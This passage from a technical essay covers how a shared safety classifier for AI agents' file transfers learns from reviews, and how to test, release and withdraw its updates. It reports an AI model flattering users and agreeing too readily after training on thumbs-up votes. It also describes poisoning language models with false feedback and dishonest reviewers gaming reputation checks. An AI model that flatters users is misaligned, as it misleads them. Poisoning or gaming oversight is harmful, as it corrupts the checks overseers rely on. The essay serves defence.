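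The pooled rate is fairly close to the large tenant's rate and far from everyone else's. It is too low for automatic release at a leak cost of 20, which requires a rate of 0.952, but a leak cost of 5 requires only 0.833. If the large tenant had sent 1,200 reviews at the same rate, the pooled rate would be 0.838, and the provider might start automatically releasing files at tenants where 90% of the blocked files are harmful. Releasing a file there has an expected loss of 4.5, compared with 0.1 for blocking it.

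The pooled rate is also misleading as a prior. With a prior mean of 0.82 and a strength of 10, the posterior mean at another tenant passes 0.952 after 28 straight releases, compared with 165 for a prior mean of 0.17 at the same strength.

The provider gets a mean of 0.17 if it caps each tenant's contribution at 10 reviews. The large tenant's record then counts as 9 releases and 1 refusal, and the pooled rate is 19/110. The table compares several caps. Its last column gives the standard error of the pooled rate if all tenants had the same true share of 20%.

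| Most reviews counted per tenant | Pooled rate | Total reviews counted | Typical error if tenants were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.82 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 0.50 | 200 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 0.17 | 110 | 3.6 points |
| 2 | 0.12 | 102 | 3.9 points |

If tenants are alike, the large tenant's 900 reviews are the provider's best evidence, and a cap of 10 nearly triples the error. The cap is worth the extra error only if tenants differ, which the provider can check by measuring the spread between them.

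The cap of 2 amounts to per-tenant weighting, in which every tenant with any reviews counts equally, so one careless click at a tenant with two reviews moves the pooled rate as much as 450 clicks at the large tenant. The two-level model from the previous section needs no cap. With a prior strength of 10, it gives the large tenant about six times the weight of a tenant with two reviews, and the pooled rate is 0.18.

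The large tenant loses nothing under any of these schemes, because its 900 reviews still count in full in its local layer. With a Beta(2, 8) prior, its estimate is 0.89.

Caps work less well for training examples than for rates. Suppose 9 of the 900 reviews involve an unusual file type that the classifier misreads at every tenant. If the provider keeps only 10 reviews, chosen at random, it has a 90% chance of losing all 9. It would do better to keep every review and give each one a weight of 1/90.

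### Training on the classifier's own decisions

Weighting tenants fairly doesn't help if the labels came from the classifier itself. When nobody reviews a blocked file, the log contains only the block. If the provider treats every unreviewed block as a confirmed harm, the next version learns to repeat the current version's mistakes. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) calls this error amplification. In its example, a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care is dying, doctors switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction.

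They simulated this with about 31,000 records from an intensive care unit in Boston. They trained models on data from 1996 to 1998 to predict death within 48 hours, then updated them on each later year's data and tested them on the following year's patients, up to 2019. Whenever a model wrongly predicted death, the simulation changed the recorded outcome to death before the next update. This is a worst case, since real doctors would ignore some of the predictions. The team also used two public datasets, on income and credit risk.

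The choice of threshold had a large effect. The threshold with the best initial F1 score wrongly flagged 19% of the hospital patients who survived. A stricter threshold wrongly flagged 9% and had a lower initial F1 score, but it gave better predictions on average after 2002. On the income and credit data, the thresholds with the best F1 scores had false-positive rates of 12% and 36%. An operator that tunes only for accuracy at launch may therefore choose a threshold that does a lot of damage later.

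Larger models deteriorated faster when the initial false-positive rate was 20%, because they were flexible enough to learn the wrong labels. At 10%, size made no clear difference. Updating more often made the model worse if it discarded old data, but did no significant harm if it kept training on all of it. This is a problem for a provider that discounts old evidence to keep up with changes such as a new auditor, since its oldest labels may be the only ones that predate the classifier's influence. The provider can keep a set of human-reviewed labels at full weight and discount only the counts behind individual permissions.

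Finding the wrong labels afterwards was hard. On the credit data, none of the three methods that Adam and colleagues tried did better than chance. On the hospital data, the most effective remedy was a crude one, which was to leave out every new case that the current model had flagged. A provider could similarly leave out of its training data any block that no person had reviewed.

Human correction worked better than a stricter threshold. In one comparison, one model had a 20% false-positive rate but only a random half of its errors changed the labels, while another had a 10% rate and all of its errors did. Both started with about the same number of wrong labels, but the first deteriorated much less. A stricter threshold removes only the errors near the threshold, whereas random corrections also catch errors the model is confident about. The provider should therefore review some blocks with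 very high scores, even though most of them will be correct.

A simple calculation shows how much review the provider needs. In the running example, the classifier makes 20 false blocks a month. Suppose every retraining repeats the false blocks that nobody corrected and adds $e$ new ones, and that reviewers correct a share $q$ of the existing ones. The number of false blocks then follows

$$F_{t+1} = (1-q)F_t + e,$$

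and levels off at $e/q$. If $e$ is 5 and reviewers correct half, it settles at 10 a month. If they correct a tenth, it settles at 50. If they correct none, it reaches 80 after 12 updates and keeps rising, while the log shows no errors at all, because every unreviewed block counts as correct.

The hospital results may overstate the danger for this provider, whose 20 false blocks are only 0.2% of its acceptable actions. But because harm is rare in its traffic, those 20 would still make up a fifth of the labels marked harmful. Learning from a model's own output can also work well. *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (Ingram, 2020) found that models retrained on selected predictions of their own generally did better on new data than models that never updated. The outcome depends on how the predictions are selected and whether a wrong one can change the recorded label, as it does when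 a block goes unreviewed.

Correct decisions can mislead the next version too. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that a replacement risk score becomes miscalibrated if people were already acting on the old one. Suppose the provider trained on reported leaks instead of reviews. Its classifier stops 80 of the 100 harmful transfers each month, so those 80 never appear as leaks, and the new version would learn that transfers like these are safe. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) concludes that, when retraining a model already in clinical use, removing outcomes the model may have affected could reduce this bias. For the provider, that would mean leaving blocked transfers out of any training on leak reports and using reviewers' decisions to label them instead.

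### Replacing reviewers with models trained on their decisions

All of these remedies need people who judge cases independently of the classifier, and some companies are using fewer of them. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, says that Meta replaced about half of its human moderation requests with language models in 2025 and plans to go above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The models train on past decisions by human reviewers.

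According to Meta, the models have made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations in tests since March. An insider objected that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Both can be true, because if people are wrong in 10% of decisions, a model that makes 13% fewer errors is still wrong in 8.7%, which is many posts at Meta's scale.

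An average error rate also doesn't show how errors cluster. If three people are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, their majority verdict is wrong in 2.8% of cases. Asking the same model three times would leave its error rate close to 8.7%, because it would mostly repeat its mistakes. When a human moderator misjudges a post, another moderator may correct the mistake on appeal, but appealing a model's mistake to the same model probably won't help.

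It is less clear who will correct the models later. Past decisions can't teach a model how to apply a new policy or recognise a new kind of abuse, and if later versions train on earlier versions' decisions, errors can build up as they did in the hospital simulation. Human reviewers might still make enough decisions, since Meta's were checking over 2 million posts a day in 2021 and a tenth of that would be 200,000. But if they see only appeals and cases where the model is uncertain, they will miss any confident errors that nobody appeals.

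Meta could reserve a random sample of posts for people who decide before they see the model's answer. Measuring an error rate near 9% to within one percentage point requires about 3,100 posts. Doing that separately for 50 languages requires about 157,000 posts, which is less than a day's work at 200,000 posts a day. Adam and colleagues recommend a similar check on a random subset of patients in hospitals.

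### Feedback that someone has falsified

Feedback poisoning means submitting false corrections to change what a system learns. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could do this to a language model using only prompts and votes on its answers. They simulated the votes, mixed them with ordinary feedback from a public dataset, and retrained two small open models.

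When 200 of 2,000 training items were false, the main model chose a false claim about an invented animal on 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. On questions about financial news, it chose false headlines 81% of the time, up from 34%. It also came to prefer code with a known security weakness, which it produced in 60% of open-ended programming answers. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a provider that checked only general ability would not have noticed these changes.

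The effect was much weaker in other conditions. At the same volume of false feedback, the invented animal and the false news didn't appear when the model answered freely. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 items were false, the false content appeared in 16% of free answers. With a second training method, the false option's rate was only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in free answers. These figures suggest that the training method matters a great deal, although Hillel and colleagues call the second method's results comparable to the first's. They used models with about 7 billion parameters and couldn't test the safeguards of commercial systems.

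Hillel and colleagues' result on dilution is the most relevant one for a shared classifier. With 100 false items among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false headlines 73% of the time. The effect depended mainly on the number of false items and much less on their share. They suggest this is because honest feedback about other subjects doesn't correct the model on this one.

The same reasoning applies to the provider's counts. Thousands of honest reviews of brochures do not correct false reviews of one obscure destination. If all the reviews of that destination are false, 61 of them are enough to pass the lower-bound test. Honest reviews of the same destination do help. If honest reviewers had also judged 61 files for that destination and released 12, the estimate would be only 0.60.

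Results on bandits with corrupted rewards show why the review rate matters. Suppose an attacker can falsify $C$ answers. Until those run out, the method's data are the same as if the false answers were true, so no method can avoid some loss that grows with $C$. A method that rarely rechecks a decision can lose far more than $C$. If the provider reviews 1% of transfers to a trusted destination, 20 false answers last for about 2,000 transfers. If a tenth of those transfers are leaks, 200 leaks get through before the first true answer arrives. At a review rate of 10%, the same 20 answers last for 200 transfers, and about 20 leaks get through.

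Attackers can also use false corrections to block legitimate messages. A business could report a rival's messages as harmful, and a few reports might be enough because blocking a message requires less evidence than releasing one. Applying automatic blocks only to the tenant that reported the problem, as suggested earlier, limits the damage.

### Defences and their gaps

By default, LiSA accepts a general rule after five agreeing reports, which protects very little if one account can file all five. Requiring reports from five distinct tenants, as suggested earlier for privacy, also helps against this attack, because someone who controls four tenants can't get a shared rule accepted with false reports alone.

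This works only if tenants are hard to create. Someone who can open five free trial accounts can meet the requirement in an afternoon, so the provider might count only paying customers with a few months of history. It should also count a group of subsidiaries as one tenant, both here and when it applies caps. Counting tenants doesn't catch honest errors that tenants share, such as when reviewers at five companies all follow the same misleading score. It also can't protect a permission in one tenant's local layer, where there is only one tenant to count, but the provider can require several reviewers and an administrator's confirmation there.

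Another defence is to weight each reviewer's decisions by reputation, based on how well they have done on cases with known answers. The weight comes from Bayes' theorem. If a careful reviewer releases 90% of acceptable files and 10% of harmful ones, each release multiplies the odds that the file is acceptable by 9. The tired reviewers from earlier release 97% of acceptable files and 86% of harmful ones, so each of their releases multiplies the odds by only 1.13. If everyone decides independently, releases from two careful reviewers are therefore as strong evidence that a file is acceptable as releases from about 37 tired ones.

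But reputation measures past accuracy, and a dishonest reviewer can be accurate on everything except the files that matter to them. Suppose a reviewer who normally releases 10% of harmful files deliberately releases one more in every hundred. In a test of 400 harmful files, that adds 4 errors to an expected 40, which is less than the 6 by which the total typically varies by chance. A good reputation also passes to anyone who takes over the account. New reviewers, meanwhile, start with little weight even if they know more than anyone else about their company's auditor. For permissions that could cause serious harm, the provider should choose at random who reviews each case, so that nobody can count on judging their own files.

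The provider can also replace the average of tenants' rates with a more robust measure, such as the median. Suppose honest tenants' rates follow a Beta(2, 8) distribution, but 20 of the 200 tenants falsely report that all of their blocks were mistakes. The average rises from 20% to 28%, while the median rises only from 18% to about 20%. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest few percent of tenants before averaging, has a similar effect.

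However, robust averages can exclude unusual customers as well as attackers. In the earlier example with two groups, 25 of the 200 tenants had false-block shares around 90% for legitimate reasons. The median would be close to 10% with or without those tenants, and trimming an eighth of tenants from each end would remove nearly all of them. The median also fails when tenants have very few reviews. With two reviews each and true shares from Beta(2, 8), about 65% of tenants would have no releases at all, so the median would be zero. It is better to use the median only for tenants with enough reviews, and to investigate outliers before excluding them.

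### Failures that reached many users at once

Even without an attack or a feedback loop, one faulty update can affect every tenant on the same day. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) point out that an update meant to improve a cloud classification service can introduce new errors in the systems that call it. Suppose a classifier has a 1% chance of a bad update each month. If 200 tenants each had their own classifier, about two of them would get a bad update in a typical month. If they all shared one classifier, all 200 would get a bad update together about once in eight years. The average number of affected tenants is the same, but a review team that can handle two may not be able to handle 200, and the provider would lose its usual source of corrections when it needed them most.

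Something like this happened at Discord, a messaging platform with more than 200 million monthly users. Between May and early July 2026, it wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts for posting harmless images. According to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026), the company's chief technology officer attributed about 8,000 of the bans to harmless images that didn't resemble grids. The officer attributed only about 200 to grid-like images, such as chessboards and game inventories, which were the cause given in headlines.

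Discord compares uploads with known harmful material and flags those that look similar. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) describes perceptual hashing, a common way to do this, which a Reddit user suggested Discord was probably using. Perceptual hashing shrinks an image to a small grey version, divides that into squares, and records how bright each square is compared with its neighbours. This removes much of the detail, which may be why a chessboard could resemble an unrelated image.

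False matches are normal in such a system, and Discord had planned for them. A flag was supposed to pause the user's uploads until staff had checked the image, but a bug caused it to ban the account instead. The same bug kept the ban in place after staff had reviewed and cleared the account, so their correct overrides had no effect. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) records both faults. Discord says it has restored every affected account, although Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) mentions that a community note on the company's post disputed this.

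One bug in a shared enforcement system led to the bans, and nothing in Discord's explanation suggests that learning from feedback caused them. A daily count of accounts still banned after staff had cleared them would have revealed the second fault within days, because the count should have been zero. If Discord had trained a classifier on account status, the bug could have done further damage, because each of these bans would have looked like a confirmed violation. A provider should take its labels from the reviewer's decision and check separately that the decision took effect.

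Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, had a comparable problem in spring 2025, when a machine learning model marked legitimate messages from Gmail accounts as spam. The error reached many organisations because they relied on the same model. Microsoft said the messages resembled those used in spam attacks. Spam filters often learn from users' reports, but Microsoft's explanation doesn't show that reports caused this error.

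Learning from feedback contributed to a failure at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept this sycophancy in check. Hillel and colleagues cite the episode to illustrate the risks of learning from user feedback, although it involved no attack.

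Defences against poisoning, such as capping each user's votes, counting distinct accounts or taking a median, would not have removed the overall preference for agreeable answers, because many people gave those votes honestly. The votes measured whether people liked an answer, but OpenAI also needed the model to disagree with people when they were wrong. A safety classifier that learns from satisfaction ratings has the same weakness, because most people are happier when it lets their file through.

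## Testing, releasing and withdrawing an update

None of these defences guarantees that a particular update is good. The provider therefore has to test each update before it reaches all 200 tenants, and be able to take it back afterwards. A sensible order is:

1. Freeze a held-out set of labelled cases before anyone designs the update, and keep related cases together.
2. Replay past traffic through the old and new versions.
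3. Have people label decisions that changed.
4. Run the new version silently on live traffic while the old one still decides.
5. Release the update to a few tenants, then to more.
6. Monitor each tenant separately.
7. Withdraw the update if it crosses a limit that the provider set before the release.

A rule that blocks one file at one tenant hardly needs all seven steps. A change to the shared model does.

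### A held-out set that stays separate

A held-out set contains cases that nobody uses to design or train the update. Splitting cases at random isn't enough to keep it separate from the training data. If an employee sends the auditor files in batches of five from the same folder, and the provider assigns each file to training or testing by coin toss, about 15 of every 16 batches will end up on both sides. The test will then partly measure whether the classifier has memorized the folder. Pal and colleagues keep related conversations, near-duplicates and variants of one attack campaign on the same side of the split, and limit how many cases can come from one source.

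At Uber, a new policy must pass on three test sets: clear-cut cases, attacks and samples of real traffic. A single average could hide worse results on attacks behind better results on ordinary inputs. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that an update can reduce a model's robustness to attack as well as its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

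A frozen test set also becomes less reliable as a team reuses it to choose between candidates. If a team tests 20 candidates on 400 cases and each has a true accuracy of 90%, the best score could be nearly 3 percentage points too high by chance. The provider should keep a second set for testing only the final candidate, and replace both sets from time to time.

### Why only changed decisions need labels

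To replay traffic, the provider runs both versions on the same past items, applies each tenant's own rules and thresholds, and compares the final decisions. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, builds a test for updates on this comparison. Let $D$ be the new version's loss on an item minus the old version's, and let $A$ be 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match. When they match, both versions incur the same loss whatever the right answer was, so $D$ is 0. The average change in loss is therefore

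$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[D] = \mathbb{E}[DA], \qquad |\Delta| \le B\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of decisions that changed and $B$ is the largest loss one decision can cause. As Balachandran acknowledges, statisticians have compared classifiers on the cases where they differ since at least 1947.

This can greatly reduce the number of decisions the provider has to label. If 1,500 of 1,000,000 replayed decisions changed, a random sample of 300 from all the traffic would contain a changed decision less than half the time. The provider would have to label about 200,000 random decisions to find 300 changed ones.

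Balachandran's method, DISCERN, has two stages. The first uses no labels and passes the update if so few decisions change that $B\rho$ must be below the operator's tolerance. Otherwise, in the second stage, people label a sample of the changed decisions, and the method applies inverse-probability weighting.

DISCERN also lets the operator check the results continuously. With an ordinary 5% test, an operator who checks at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result will get a false alarm about 19% of the time. DISCERN instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals constructed so that, with 95% probability, every one of them contains the true value, so the operator can stop whenever the answer is clear.

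In the main experiment, the intervals missed the true value in one of the 4,290 replayed data streams, although the guarantee allows 5%. DISCERN raised an alarm in 651 of the 660 streams where the update had lowered accuracy by at least two percentage points, and never raised one for a harmless update. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 56% of the harmless updates it could approve needed no labels. Those that changed more than 1% of decisions needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for random labelling.

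A smaller comparison tested four ways of choosing labels. The table gives the median number needed to reach a verdict on a harmless update.

| What people label | Up to 1% of decisions changed | 1% to 20% changed |
|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | 1,476 | 2,098 |
| Random traffic, supplemented by a model's guesses | 2,232 | 2,845 |
| Any traffic that a model considers informative | 1,474 | 1,948.5 |
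| Changed decisions only (DISCERN) | 0 | 70 |

The last column covers only 29 updates, and Balachandran had to adapt the competing methods himself. Still, the large gap between the last two rows suggests that most of the saving comes from leaving out unchanged decisions.

The guarantee assumes stable traffic. When Balachandran made the data drift, the intervals missed a moving average in 6.4% of streams under gradual change and 15.9% under sudden bursts. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 items reduced the miss rates to 0.01% and 6.5%, counted per window instead of per stream.

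A one-point tolerance would also be far too loose for the provider. In its file-sending category, the classifier makes 40 mistakes in 10,000 actions. An update that blocked nothing would make 100, which is only 0.6 percentage points more, so it could pass. The provider should count a missed harm as 20 wrongful blocks, as in the cost rule, and set its tolerance in those units. This makes the label-free stage much less useful for updates that loosen the classifier. If all 1,500 changes are from block to allow, the loss could rise by as much as 30,000, while the classifier's current loss on a million such actions is about 42,000. If all the changes are from allow to block, the loss could rise by at most 1,500.

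Overrides also can't replace the sample, because DISCERN requires that the choice of what to label not depend on the outcome. Balachandran warns that labelling an item because a user complained invalidates the guarantee.

### A release decision from 300 labels

Suppose all 1,500 changes are from block to allow. Reviewers label 300 of them, chosen at random, and find none harmful. If a share $x$ of the changes is harmful, the chance of finding none is about $(1-x)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

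$$x = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

That is about 1%, or 15 harmful files among the 1,500. (The sample covers a fifth of the changes, and an exact calculation that allows for this gives 13.) In the worst case of 15 harmful files, the update adds 15 missed harms, for a loss of 300, and removes 1,485 false blocks, so the total loss falls by 1,185.

If the sample had contained five harmful files, the bound would have been about 3.5%, or 52 files. In the worst case, the update would then cause a loss of 1,040 and remove 1,448 false blocks, so it would still pass the cost rule. But the provider should first look for what the five files have in common. If they all went to personal email accounts, a narrower update could keep most of the benefit.

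The result also depends on how many harmful files the reviewers miss. Suppose they miss 86%, like the tired reviewers earlier, and further investigation clears every file they refuse. Finding no harm in 300 files is then compatible with a harmful share of 7.1%, or about 106 files. The worst-case loss would be about 2,130, well above the 1,394 false blocks removed. The provider therefore needs to include test cases with known answers here too.

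When the classifier blocked an upload and the agent tried another route, replay can't show what the agent would have done if the upload had gone through. A classifier built on a language model may also give different answers to the same input. Running the old version twice on the same inputs shows how many answers change by chance.

A random sample works well for estimating the harm but less well for finding examples of it. *RiskBlend* (Srinivasan and Raphael, 2026) ranks cases by how likely they are to be new mistakes. Its score combines how far the predicted probability moved, whether it crossed the threshold, how the nearby training data changed, and how close the case is to confirmed mistakes. *RiskBlend* ranked new mistakes earlier, on average, than the competing methods in all 80 combinations of classifier and type of update.

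Those competing methods relied mostly on one model's confidence, so much of the gain could come from comparing two versions. When the only decisions are allow and block, every new mistake is a case where the two versions decide differently, so the provider needs to rank only those cases. It should keep the random sample separate from the ranked cases, because including the highest-ranked ones would make the update look worse than it is.

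### New mistakes on cases that used to be right

An update can make fewer mistakes overall and still get some cases wrong that the old version got right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call these cases negative flips in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They trained the same type of image classifier twice from different random starting points. The error rates were almost equal, at 30.24% and 30.29%, but the second classifier got 6.44% of all images wrong that the first had got right. A user who moved from the first to the second would see a new mistake in about one of every 16 images.

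Yan and colleagues reduced this by adding a penalty to training for moving away from the old model's outputs. Each example's penalty has the weight

$$\alpha + \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the old model was right}],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. The new model is then freer to depart from the old one's mistakes than from its correct answers. Negative flips fell to 2.35%, and the error rate rose slightly to 30.47%. Combining many models cut flips to 1.70% and also lowered the error rate, but Yan and colleagues consider that too expensive for large services. Work on the problem continues, for example in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

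For a safety classifier, "right" has to mean that a person confirmed the decision, or the penalty will preserve the old version's false blocks.

New mistakes are especially damaging once people have learned when to trust the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who knows that a 95% accurate system is reliable for elderly patients. Its replacement is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so the doctor trusts it in the cases it gets wrong.

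In one experiment, paid workers played an online game in which an AI helper judged whether objects were defective. They could accept its answer or work out the right one themselves and earn nothing. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. After 75 of 150 rounds, an update raised the helper's accuracy from 80% to 85% for some workers. They did better if the updated helper made no new kinds of mistake. If it made new kinds, they earned less than workers whose helper was never updated, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

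The game measured workers' earnings, not how much they said they trusted the helper. It also told them the result of every choice, whereas a reviewer who releases a harmful file may never find out, so the damage could last longer in a review queue. For example, a reviewer who has learned that the classifier is reliable on contracts may check them only briefly even after an update has made the classifier worse at them.

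Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one keeps. When they trained models on 200 examples and then retrained them on 5,000, compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%, although every model improved overall. A training penalty similar to Yan and colleagues' raised compatibility, at first with little loss of performance. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users. In one of its experiments, the trade-off between compatibility and performance improved by about 4% for some groups of users and about 60% for another. A provider with one shared model can't adapt the penalty to each tenant, but it can tell each tenant's reviewers which kinds of decision have changed.

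### Silent runs and staged release

In a silent run, also called shadow mode, the new version scores live traffic but has no effect on it. The run covers files and attacks too recent for the replay, and shows whether the new version is fast enough. It also allows safe labelling, because a file that only the new version would release stays blocked. Pal and colleagues use such a run to find disagreements, then let the new policy make real decisions on a limited scale. The same fixed copy of the policy goes through every stage, so nobody can edit it after the tests.

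A small first stage limits the damage but provides little evidence about rare harms. The table uses the worst case from the release example and covers a period in which tenants generate a million decisions in total.

| Share of traffic on the new version | Changed decisions | Harmful ones on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 10% | 150 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 100% | 1,500 | 15 | Nearly 100% |

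Even in this worst case, a week with no harmful releases would be normal at the 1% stage. That stage is better for finding crashes and sudden jumps in the number of blocks. A harmful release also goes unnoticed unless someone reviews it, so the provider should run the old version alongside the new one to see which decisions differ. At 1%, only 15 decisions differ, and people can check them all before the files go out.

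Dividing a release by tenant is usually better than dividing it by individual decision, because otherwise an employee could send the same file twice and get two different answers. The first group should include small and unusual tenants. If it contains only large companies with their own security teams, the provider will learn little about other tenants.

Shared lists need the same stages. A new entry on Uber's central list of attacks quickly protects every agent, but an entry that also matches harmless requests would reach them all just as quickly.

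### Harm that the total hides

Suppose one tenant accounts for only 6 of the 1,500 changes, and all six allow client records to be sent to an auditor the tenant has just dismissed. The other 1,494 changes each remove a false block. The update looks excellent overall, with an added loss of 120, even though this tenant gets six leaks and no benefit.

The random sample of 300 has a 26% chance of missing all six. If the provider instead labels one changed decision from every tenant that has any, it needs at most 200 labels and is certain to find one of the six. It can then choose the remaining decisions to label at random and use inverse-probability weights to estimate the total.

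Proving that the update is safe for each tenant is much harder. Balachandran's method can give separate verdicts for parts of the traffic by dividing the permitted 5% error between them, which leaves 0.025% for each of 200 tenants. Even with a sample size fixed in advance, the provider would need about 170 clean labels per tenant to show that fewer than 1 in 21 of that tenant's changed decisions are harmful. The average tenant has only seven or eight changed decisions, so for most tenants the provider can only check each one. Labelling all 1,500 would take 300 units of reviewers' time, at 0.2 each. That equals the worst-case loss from harmful files in a single period, and the update may stay in use for many periods.

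After release, Pal and colleagues track each agent's allow and block rates and record the policy version behind every decision. They treat a change in those rates as a reason to investigate, not as an error rate, since a fall in blocks could mean fewer false blocks or more missed harms. The provider also has to allow for chance. If it tests each of 200 tenants for a change every day at the 5% significance level, it will get about ten false alarms a day even if nothing has changed.

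### Approving many updates in a row

Several updates can together make a classifier unacceptably worse, even if each is acceptable on its own. If each monthly update is allowed to raise the loss by 5%, twelve could raise it by 80%. Medical statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes an automatic system for approving updates to medical software. The system uses a range of approval policies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. It can also abstain from making a prediction, at a fixed loss $\delta$. Feng proves that the average loss stays below $\delta$ plus a chosen margin if conditions don't change too quickly and each period supplies a random sample with correct labels. In tests, the system abstained more often when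 performance kept dropping and approved updates faster when conditions were stable.

The provider would decline by sending a file to a reviewer. An average over time can look acceptable even when one month was terrible, and the provider rarely has correct labels for a random sample of its traffic. Feng's work is mainly interesting as an early attempt to automate approval.

Balachandran's method can spread its permitted error over a long series of updates, so that the chance of even one false verdict stays below 5%. Small losses can still add up, because twelve correct verdicts that each allow one extra point of error could together allow almost 12 points. The provider should therefore also compare every candidate with a fixed older version.

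### Withdrawing an update and its evidence

The provider should decide before release what will trigger a withdrawal. For example, it might return a tenant to the old version after one confirmed leak among that tenant's changed decisions, and withdraw the update everywhere if similar leaks appear at a second tenant. To switch back quickly, it has to keep the old version ready to run. It must restore the model, policy text, thresholds and local rules together, then check that live decisions have changed back.

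The evidence that led to a bad update remains after the provider restores the old version. If one tenant's labels turn out to be false, the next update could repeat the error. The provider therefore needs to record each label's source and date, and every rule, rate and model version that used it.

Rates are the easiest to repair. In the earlier example of one large tenant in a small pool, removing that tenant's reviews lowers the pooled rate from 82% to 10%. The provider then has to recheck every permission that relied on the old rate. With a prior strength of 10, a permission that opened at another tenant after 28 straight releases now has a posterior mean of 0.76, so it has to close.

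A shared rule that needed reports from five tenants no longer has enough if one of the five drops out. Model weights are harder to correct, because the provider can't subtract one tenant's examples from them. It has to go back to a version from before those examples arrived and repeat the later training without them. It also has to remove any labels that the affected versions produced.

The last task is to repair the wrong decisions the withdrawn version made. The provider can run the restored version on everything the withdrawn one decided and have people review the cases where the two disagree. For false blocks, the provider can release the files and tell the senders, some of whom will have given up on sending them. For leaks, it can warn the tenant, disable a shared link or replace an exposed password. The reviewed cases also make good tests for the next update.

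### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used in areas such as hiring and credit. A filter for outgoing files would probably not count as high-risk on its own, though it might as part of such a system. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the rule on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article does not require the system to learn from their overrides.

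Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. A provider that trains on its own unreviewed blocks would struggle to meet this requirement. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Balachandran suggests that DISCERN's records could support the Act's logging and monitoring duties, but doesn't claim that the records satisfy those duties.

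Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to let people complain free of charge for at least six months after a moderation decision, including a decision to leave reported content up. If a complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't rely solely on automated means to make them. A platform should therefore keep enough records to explain a moderation decision six months later, even if it has since replaced the classifier.

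US rules for medical devices offer a useful model for planning updates in advance. Feng describes a 2019 proposal by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under which a manufacturer would specify the changes it expected to make and how it would keep the device safe. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans, called predetermined change control plans, in 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

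The provider could agree on a similar plan with its tenants. The plan might let software add a block at the tenant that reported a harm, require an administrator and a reviewed sample before any new permission, and require all seven steps for a change to the shared model. It should state the limits for withdrawal so nobody has to negotiate them during an incident.
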